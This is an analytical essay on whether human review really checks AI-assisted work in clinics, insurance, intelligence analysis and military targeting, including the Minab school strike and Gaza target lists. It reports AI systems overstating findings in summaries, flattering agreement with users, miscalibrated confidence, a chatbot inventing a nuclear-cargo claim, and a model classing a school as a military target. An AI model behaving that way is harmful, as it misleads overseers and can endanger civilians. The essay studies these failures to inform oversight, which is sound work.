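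Penda Health, a primary-care provider, has a less demanding way of letting clinicians go first at its clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes software that checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red rating. Green means the software detected no problems. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow alert but must look at a red one. The study covered 39,849 visits, and doctors who reviewed a sample judged that clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

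This design interrupts the clinician only when the software rates a mistake as serious, so it adds little time to ordinary visits, but it depends on the software to recognise serious mistakes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards.

### Signing in bulk

In all these trials a doctor kept the power to decide and saw one patient at a time. A case from American health insurance shows what can happen when authorization speeds up too. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) of ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. A computer system had picked out the claims, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2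 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing the refusals 50 at a time.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. To give each claim five minutes, Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Even the "quasi-automation" that worried the Canadian witness involved a longer review than these claims got. Nobody can weigh a medical question in 1.2 seconds, so any judgment in these refusals came from the people who wrote the system's rules.

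Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says the system is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and compares a treatment's code with the codes for the illnesses that justify it. Cigna says this helps it pay routine claims faster, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long people will need rehabilitation, and the company similarly says the software guides its staff and does not decide coverage.

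Part of Cigna's defence is reasonable. If a claim fails only because two codes don't match, a doctor may have nothing to add, and it would be more honest to say that a rule made the decision. But a patient whose claim is refused after treatment still gets the bill, and a doctor's signature suggests that someone medically trained considered the case. Because the system had already marked these claims for refusal, a doctor without time to look would let the refusal stand. The Utah acne pilot relaxed its reviews only after physicians had checked a run of individual prescriptions. A similar check on a random sample of refused claims would show how often a doctor who read the files would have approved them.

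### What happens to skill

Every trial so far has lasted hours or months and tested doctors who trained before the AI was available. Doctors who rely on it for years may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights suspicious spots helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

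Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked instead at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software at four Polish centres that had recently introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

Critics doubt that lost skill explains the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period. Doctors with a heavier workload may have searched less carefully even if they hadn't lost any skill. The study also wasn't randomised, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs confirmation. Three months seems a short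 time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough for them to get used to AI doing some of the searching.

If the loss is real, how much it matters depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose the software raises the detection rate by 14 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 30 percent of its colonoscopies. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different hospitals.

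When a doctor has to answer before seeing the AI's opinion, any loss of skill would weaken every first answer, because the doctor gives it unaided. But answering first also gives the doctor practice in each case, which might prevent the loss. None of these trials lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

For now, the evidence favours fast preparation at intake and triage, where doctors saved time without measurable harm, although only the mammography trial followed patients long enough to show what its readers had missed. AI advice usually improved doctors' judgment as well, but often saved them no time. When doctors must answer before seeing the AI's advice, they are more likely to keep their correct opinions, but they also keep many of their mistakes. The extra minute this takes is most worthwhile where the AI is often wrong, provided the AI has not read the doctor's answer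 and the doctor has made a serious attempt at one.

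## Does an AI summary already make part of the judgment? Evidence from intelligence analysis

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which leaders rely on an agency both to observe the world and to make sense of it. A president who distrusts a report about a foreign missile base cannot go and look, whereas a doctor who distrusts an AI's report can question the patient again. If a summary settles part of a decision before it reaches the president, the president would therefore find that hard to notice.

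### From raw report to finished assessment

Suppose a government wants to know whether a hostile country is about to test a missile. One agency photographs trucks at the launch site by satellite, and another intercepts a call between two officers. Each writes a raw report on what it collected. An analyst finds these reports, compares them with older ones and drafts an assessment, which colleagues and managers challenge before it goes to policymakers.

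Analysts call their conclusions "judgments", but in the terms used here those conclusions count as synthesis. They describe what is probably happening, and the policymaker still has to judge what to do about it.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets common rules for intelligence analysis across US agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including whether someone may be deceiving them, and separate what the sources reported from what they themselves assume or conclude. They should also assess plausible alternatives and name the future observations that would change their conclusions.

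The rules on uncertainty require analysts to express likelihood in seven standard terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate, and analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies have struggled with confidence levels because the directive required them but did not define them.

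Much gets lost even when analysts follow the rules. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished documents usually omit the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about sources.

### How a summary can settle the answer

People who want fast preparation and slow decisions need to separate synthesis from judgment. The main objection is that selecting, ordering and wording the evidence already settles much of the answer.

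An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, the policymaker thinks there is a 50% chance of a missile test. The evidence consists of the trucks, the call, and an old record showing that similar trucks visit the site every spring for maintenance.

| Evidence | How likely it is if a test is coming, compared with if not | Probability of a test if the summary omits it |
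|---|---|---|
| Trucks at the site | 3 times as likely | 33% |
| Intercepted call | 2 times as likely | 43% |
| Record of spring maintenance | A quarter as likely | 86% |

With all three pieces of evidence, the odds of a test are 3 × 2 × ¼, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. This assumes that the pieces are independent once one knows whether a test is coming. A summary that left out the maintenance record would contain only true statements, but it would raise the estimate from "likely" to "very likely". A policymaker who would put forces on alert at 80 percent would then do so, and could spend all morning on the summary without noticing the omission.

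Wording can have a similar effect. Suppose the translator noted that a verb in the call could mean either "launch" or "begin". If the summary leaves out that note, a reader might treat the call as six times as likely before a test as at other times, rather than twice as likely, which raises the probability of a test to 82 percent.

The order of the evidence matters because people form expectations quickly and then fit new information into them, as Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, explained in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He described an experiment in which people tried to identify a picture as it slowly came into focus. Those who started with a blurrier picture needed it to become clearer before they recognised it, apparently because they had to give up their early guesses. An AI summary may supply such an early guess if the analyst reads it before anything else, though recognising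 pictures is very different from assessing missile programmes.

Human analysts also select, order and word the evidence, so AI did not create this problem. But an analyst who leaves out the maintenance record has at least read it, and may remember it when a colleague asks about spring. If an AI leaves it out, perhaps nobody at the agency has read it. And if all the analysts use the same model, they may all miss the same record.

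Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more general version of this point in a 2002 paper, arguing that automating one task changes the tasks that remain. They criticized designers' frequent practice of listing what people and machines each do well and dividing the work accordingly, because it treats a machine as a simple substitute for a person. An analyst who no longer reads 200 reports has to check an AI summary of them instead, which means noticing what is missing from a text that seems complete.

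*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, applies a similar argument to language models. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, calls generative AI a "co-author of analytic reasoning" because it affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. Pfaff still considers AI well suited to translation and to filtering large collections of data. The objection therefore applies more strongly to writing the opening sentence of an assessment than to sorting reports by date, because the opening sentence settles much more of the judgment.

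### What AI summaries leave out

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured whether AI summaries distort evidence by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: replacing a statement about particular people with one about a whole category, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

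One abstract reported that a diabetes drug at two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 did, and the number rose to 80 when the researchers told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's number from 46 to 87. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they had broad conclusions.

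Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

A broader conclusion isn't always false. The researchers counted a change from "coffee did not" to "coffee does not" as broader, though it would mislead few readers. But in intelligence, the same kind of change could turn "two of the five battalions moved in March" into "the army is moving". The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025.

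*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on medical notes, in which doctors often call a diagnosis possible or suspected. When summarizing the notes, three models scored only 43 to 46 percent on preserving this uncertainty. When they distorted it, they nearly always made a tentative statement definite. A more guarded prompt raised the scores to between 56 and 63 percent, so careful instructions can help, although the instruction Peters and Chin-Yee tried backfired.

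These losses can multiply, because a raw report may pass through a summary, an assessment and a one-page brief. If each of two successive summaries kept 60 percent of the qualifications, only 36 percent would remain. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model rated the same findings as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the article's discussion section, although the study covered only one model and a few journals.

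AI summaries do well by other measures. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and in which the AI summaries contained fewer invented facts. Both sets of results can be true, because a reader who hasn't seen the original may well prefer a summary that leaves out the original's awkward qualifications.

An analyst can't rely on an AI's stated confidence to find the weak points in its summary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported 94 percent confidence on average, whether their explanations were good or bad. Current models may do better, but an agency would have to check this before it let a model choose between "likely" and "very likely".

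### Do readers and writers follow the AI?

A distorted summary does less harm if analysts form their own opinions anyway. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. As *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) recounts, people were more likely to argue for the side their assistant took.

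Later work supports this finding. A 2024 follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on societal issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* also cites an experiment in which an assistant influenced people most when it suggested whole paragraphs, which matters for an agency whose software drafts whole assessments.

No agency would deliberately buy a one-sided assistant, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that even an assistant that seems neutral has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. Analysts may be less influenced by these choices, since they know more about their subject than most people know about the social effects of social media. The policymaker who reads their work may also be affected, because *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) finds that AI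 help changes how readers perceive a writer's opinions.

The largest experiment in a national security setting tested a recommendation, not a summary. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft and give an initial answer. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

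People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a little more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is not always automation bias, because some of the advice was right and in the harder rounds nobody could check it by looking.

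*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later paper by the same team, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets knew more about AI and changed their answers less often. They were more likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when testing was unfinished (4.6 percent), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

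Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Another explanation is that the cadets had less reason to take advice because they were better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, little better than chance. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did.

In both experiments, people looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received any advice, and most then kept that answer. An analyst who reads only an AI summary has no earlier answer, so the results may understate how much a summary influences its reader. They are also a reason to let analysts see some of the raw evidence first.

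### What the agencies are doing

Intelligence agencies already use AI for most of the preparation. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA system that summarizes large volumes of public information and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were using AI by 2024.

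In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor says the report involved no humans. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives Ellis's account without that detail, so it is unclear how much people contributed.

Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" to sort incoming information, flag trends and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He said in the same sentence that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that it would "help draft key judgments". Key judgments are the main conclusions at the front of an assessment, and a busy policymaker may read nothing else. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because whoever drafts the key judgments decides which conclusion comes first and how firmly to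 state it. Both could still hold if analysts settled their conclusions first and used AI only to improve the prose.

CIA director John Ratcliffe says the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach to adopting AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The case for speed is serious because ODNI's standards require assessments to arrive in time to be useful, and even an excellent report on a missile test is no use as a warning if it arrives after the launch.

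Contributors to the CIA's journal disagree about how fast intelligence work should move. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence* warns that agencies could become obsolete without radical change, and *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes collecting, analyzing and delivering intelligence at the same time. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, worries that software that rewards speed and readability makes deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Such damage is hard to test for, because an agency would see nothing wrong until a large failure.

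The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, examined what happens when AI-assisted intelligence reaches senior officials. Its 2024 report *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* argues that refusing to use AI is also risky, because analysts could miss patterns in data they have no time to read. But it adds that AI brings new uncertainty, which analysts must explain to people without technical training. It recommends giving everyone a short explanation, and more detail to those who want it. This would help an official ask better questions, but it can't restore an intelligence report that the AI left out.

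### Slow methods that did not help

If fast synthesis is risky, agencies might require slower methods. Heuer's remedy for hypotheses formed too early was *analysis of competing hypotheses*. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, then takes each piece of evidence in turn and marks which explanations it fits. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.

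The method has performed poorly in tests, although it sounds sensible and takes time. *Review of Sensemaking* (2022) quotes a discussion of experiments by David Moore and colleagues which concludes that the method isn't very valuable for analysts beyond the novice level. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who used no set method. The trained group was better at recognising useful information, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

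Simple arithmetic helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging the estimates of several analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent. A computer can do both steps instantly. The task supplied all the hypotheses, so the experiment couldn't show whether the slower method helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a slower procedure produces better analysis.

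The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that analytic standards may turn into a bureaucratic performance. Software that compares drafts with those standards could make this worse if analysts learn to add an "alternatives" paragraph that passes the check without changing anyone's mind.

### Can AI supply the dissent?

Supporters of fast synthesis reply that AI could broaden an analyst's view. It can produce ten explanations for the trucks in a minute, argue against a draft, or search for evidence that the analyst ignored. *After the Intelligence Cycle* adds that AI could record the rejected alternatives and doubts about sources that finished documents now leave out. A policymaker could then see why the analyst dismissed the maintenance explanation.

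This is the best argument for AI in synthesis, but little evidence supports it. Pfaff warns that language models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses and may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations. She recommends using several models, labelling AI contributions and keeping human dissent. None of these measures will help much if readers ignore the alternatives, as radiologists often did when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list of diagnoses.

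An AI that reads the analyst's draft first may also agree with it too readily, as GPT-4 seemed to do with doctors. An agency should therefore have the AI propose explanations from the raw reports alone. A fair trial would use old cases whose outcomes the researchers know but the analysts and models don't, and measure whether the extra explanations made the final estimates more accurate.

### What a person still has to read

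AI can do much of retrieval quickly. It can search, remove duplicates, arrange reports by date and make rough translations that help an analyst decide what to read. It can also do arithmetic on analysts' estimates and trace each claim in a draft to its source. Mistakes in these tasks can still matter, but an analyst can find many of them by checking the documents.

A person should read the original wherever the conclusion depends on it. One way to identify these documents is to remove each piece of evidence in turn and check whether the estimate moves to a different standard term. In the missile example, removing any of the three pieces has this effect. A fourth report that was only 1.1 times as likely before a test as otherwise would raise the estimate from 60 to 62 percent, so a summary of it would be enough. The analyst also needs the original description of each important source. *Sourcing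 Requirements*, a companion directive, already requires analysts to take descriptions of intelligence sources from the source documents and to explain any substantial change.

This test can't reveal evidence that the AI never passed on, so someone should also read a random sample of what it discarded. If 2 percent of the discarded reports mattered, a sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in 1,000 mattered, the same sample would probably include none. An agency can use sampling to find out whether its AI regularly discards important evidence, but sampling is unlikely to catch the loss of a single maintenance record. To catch that kind of loss, the agency needs an analyst who knows the site well enough to ask what usually happens there in spring.

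## Does human approval catch errors when targets come faster? Evidence from military targeting

An intelligence summary that omits one record can mislead a president, who still has time to ask questions. In military targeting, a similar omission can lead to a missile strike, and the last safeguard may be the officer who approves the target. American commanders promise that a person will always make that decision, but this protects civilians only if the officer has information showing that a target is wrong and enough time to notice it.

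### From request to strike

American planners choose *deliberate* targets, such as a barracks, before an attack. *Dynamic* targets, such as a commander who steps out of a bunker, turn up during the fighting. A deliberate strike goes through about six steps, and an AI system called Maven can shorten some of the work in each.

| Step | What people do | Stage | What Maven can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
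| Request | A commander sets an aim, and staff propose targets that would serve it | Retrieval and synthesis | Finding possible targets in images and other data |
| Database and no-strike list | Staff look up what the military knows about a target and check it against a list of protected sites | Retrieval | Bringing records together on one map |
| Weapon matching | Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians | Synthesis | Ranking the available aircraft and munitions |
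| Legal advice | A military lawyer considers whether the strike would be lawful | Judgment | Summarizing documents |
| Plan | Staff work out routes and timing, and a commander approves the target | Judgment and authorization | Drafting the plan |
| Tasking order | Units receive their orders and carry them out | Execution | Sending the order |

Much of the work of choosing and checking targets happens long before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of targets that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Staff can also start *target vetting*, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but this step is optional, according to The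 Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

In the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, retired general Jack Shanahan said that a three-star commander usually approves targets, though decisions on very sensitive ones can go as high as the White House. For a dynamic target, the whole process may take less than ten minutes.

### What Maven does

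*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the system, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target. A user who selects the box gets a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that Maven also proposed routes of attack and munitions during the war. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, summarized documents and answered users' questions.

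Maven speeds up retrieval, synthesis and the sending of orders. It doesn't replace the lawyer or the commander, but it makes approval physically easy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted four clicks in a public demonstration and compared the program to customer-management software.

Maven saves a lot of time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, recalls that his people used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

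CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making judgment worse, but its figures measure only speed and output. A smaller staff can match a larger one's output and still give each target less thought. If the 2,000 staff in Iraq spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 people would full-time. Even if Maven did all the collecting and left 20 people free to do nothing but analysis, they could do only a third as much. Cukor's percentages were a rough recollection and may not describe the Iraq staff, so this comparison only suggests a possible problem.

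### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month, while Feldstein says it took 38 days.

Feldstein estimates that someone who approved the first day's targets one after another would have had about 70 seconds for each. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it would be 86 seconds. Neither figure measures how long anyone took. Several commanders may have approved targets at the same time, and people had studied many of these sites for years. Approvers may have spent less than 70 seconds on a familiar target because they assumed somebody had already checked it.

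In Shanahan's experience, forces at war work through their prepared target list in about two weeks, and then commanders ask for more. Staff must find these new targets during the fighting, with less time to study them, and AI can supply as many candidates as commanders want. Shanahan worries that officers will then approve targets without really examining them.

The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection teams while the number of targets grew. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that these teams shrank by roughly 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Both changes reduced the time available to review each target. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in eight hours would have about 29 seconds for each.

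However, the remaining reviewer did not have to review every target in a day. At half an hour each, 1,000 deliberate targets would take ten people a little over six working days, or one person about three months. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have done these reviews before it began.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force, in the southern town of Minab. The compound also contained the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the most detailed account of that morning. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound,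 including the school, at around 10:45.

Counts of the dead differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer published an early count of at least 175, and Iranian state media settled on 168. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, puts the total between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The failure began at the retrieval stage. The building had once been part of the military base, but Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than ten years ago. Satellite pictures showed a separate entrance and new walls by 2017, and a soccer pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets.

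That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. Futurism cites a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command worked out the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

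The no-strike list could have been a second chance to discover the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon office responsible for updating it, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date. The updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

During synthesis, staff entered the compound into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that used to take hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictory intelligence, although Torpey notes that it isn't clear why. Each group could therefore believe that the checking had happened somewhere else.

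Less is known about judgment and authorization. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the attack left less time for additional confirmation. No one from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. It is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Shanahan assumes approval came very quickly because the compound was already on the standing list.

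The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school, and President Trump has suggested that Iran hit it. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. A United Nations mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the school strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission said this failure "went beyond mere negligence".

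### Were people or AI to blame?

Albergotti reported in Semafor in March that former military officials and others who knew parts of the bombing campaign blamed the people who had gathered intelligence and read satellite photographs. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this target had been on file for years. An AI that searched the internet could even have prevented the strike.

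In a Bloomberg investigation published in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described several preventable failures, including bad intelligence, old images and too much trust in Maven. Palantir responds that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People created the wrong entry, and Maven may have worked exactly as its designers intended. But automation bias can occur even when a machine works as intended, if people skip a check because they believe the machine does it.

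It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The database would have contained the same mistake. But if American forces could have attacked only 100 targets that day, the compound might not have been among them, or someone might have had time to look it up. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so a naval facility there could have ranked high even on a short list.

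Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Palantir has a contract worth more than $1 billion, Shanahan founded the Maven project, and officials may prefer to blame software rather than their commanders. Shanahan also says he has few facts about the strike and bases his doubt that AI was the root cause on his 36 years of military service. The Pentagon has not yet published its report. So far, the explanation that the database was outdated is well supported by several accounts, while the claim of overreliance on Maven comes mainly from officials whom Bloomberg did not name.

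### Using AI to check

After the strike, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that the military now also uses more public information and has stricter rules for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

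Software that quickly flags doubtful targets for analysts to check could save them a great deal of time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. Analysts would then examine 114 files, of which 16 are wrong. At half an hour each, that would take 57 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list.

Four wrong targets would remain among the 886 that the software did not flag. An approver would probably trust these more than before, because the software had checked them and found no problems. Before the strike, Maven's users trusted it to make a check that it did not make, and they can still trust it too much now that the check exists.

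Maven also can't correct the military's main database. If an analyst removes a school from one strike plan but nobody updates the database, the school can appear in the next plan.

A language model might not identify a school either. The testing company Vals ran simulated targeting tasks that included a primary school in Iran, and Claude Opus 5.5 classed the school as a military target between 69 and 72 percent of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This result counts against the hope that AI would easily have prevented the strike, but how strongly depends on what information the model was given, because no model can identify a school from a record that describes only a base.

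AI can also add its own errors. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. Asking for the source would have shown that this claim had none, but in Minab it would have led to an official record.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

People had built the target list that included the school. In Gaza, according to press reports, Israeli forces have used AI to create target lists. A system called Gospel nominates buildings as targets, and one called Lavender nominates people it rates as likely members of Hamas or other armed groups.

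In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by the AI system Lavender before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a congressional hearing whose record includes the article. Just Security mentions reports that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that its systems are tools for analysts and that analysts must examine each target independently.

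Feldstein cites reports that about 10 percent of strikes based on such systems in Gaza were errors. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 approvals would take about five and a half hours. If the reported rate is right and the officers caught none of the errors, about 100 of those approvals would be mistakes. Confirming that a target is male will reveal some mistakes, such as a woman carrying a suspect's phone, but it can't show whether a man belongs to Hamas. To check that, an officer would have to review the evidence behind the system's rating, which would take more than 20 seconds.

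Nobody has published the error rate of analysts working alone on the same people, so the 10 percent figure doesn't show that Lavender was worse than they were. No error rate for the strikes in Iran is public either. Shanahan wants the military to compare how people, machines and the two together performed after each campaign. Medical researchers used the same kind of comparison to learn when a doctor's veto helps.

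### What American policy requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Shanahan points out that it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. It requires senior officials to review such a weapon before designers develop it and again before troops use it.

It is unclear whether the requirement still applies. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a January memo on AI had apparently removed it for operators of autonomous weapons. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described it as existing policy that a new bill would make law.

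The directive has a larger gap, because it was written for weapons and Maven is a planning tool. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal to have the Pentagon issue guidelines for AI that recommends targets, plans operations or matches weapons to targets.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said more broadly that AI should stay under human control.

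If Petraeus is right that a human made the decision to strike the school, a rule that only requires a human decision would not have stopped the strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, published a letter asking Congress to require that the person who approves a target have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is a better standard, though the time requirement is easier to write into law because an inspector can measure it. Whether the information was adequate may become clear only after the strike.

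### Who sets the clock

Opponents of fast targeting base their case on the law of war, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to verify a target and spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a commander under fire may do less checking. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an army can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for checking less. It wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards, including limits on speed and scale that keep targeting within what people can understand. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly argues that people need time to make the judgments the law requires of them.

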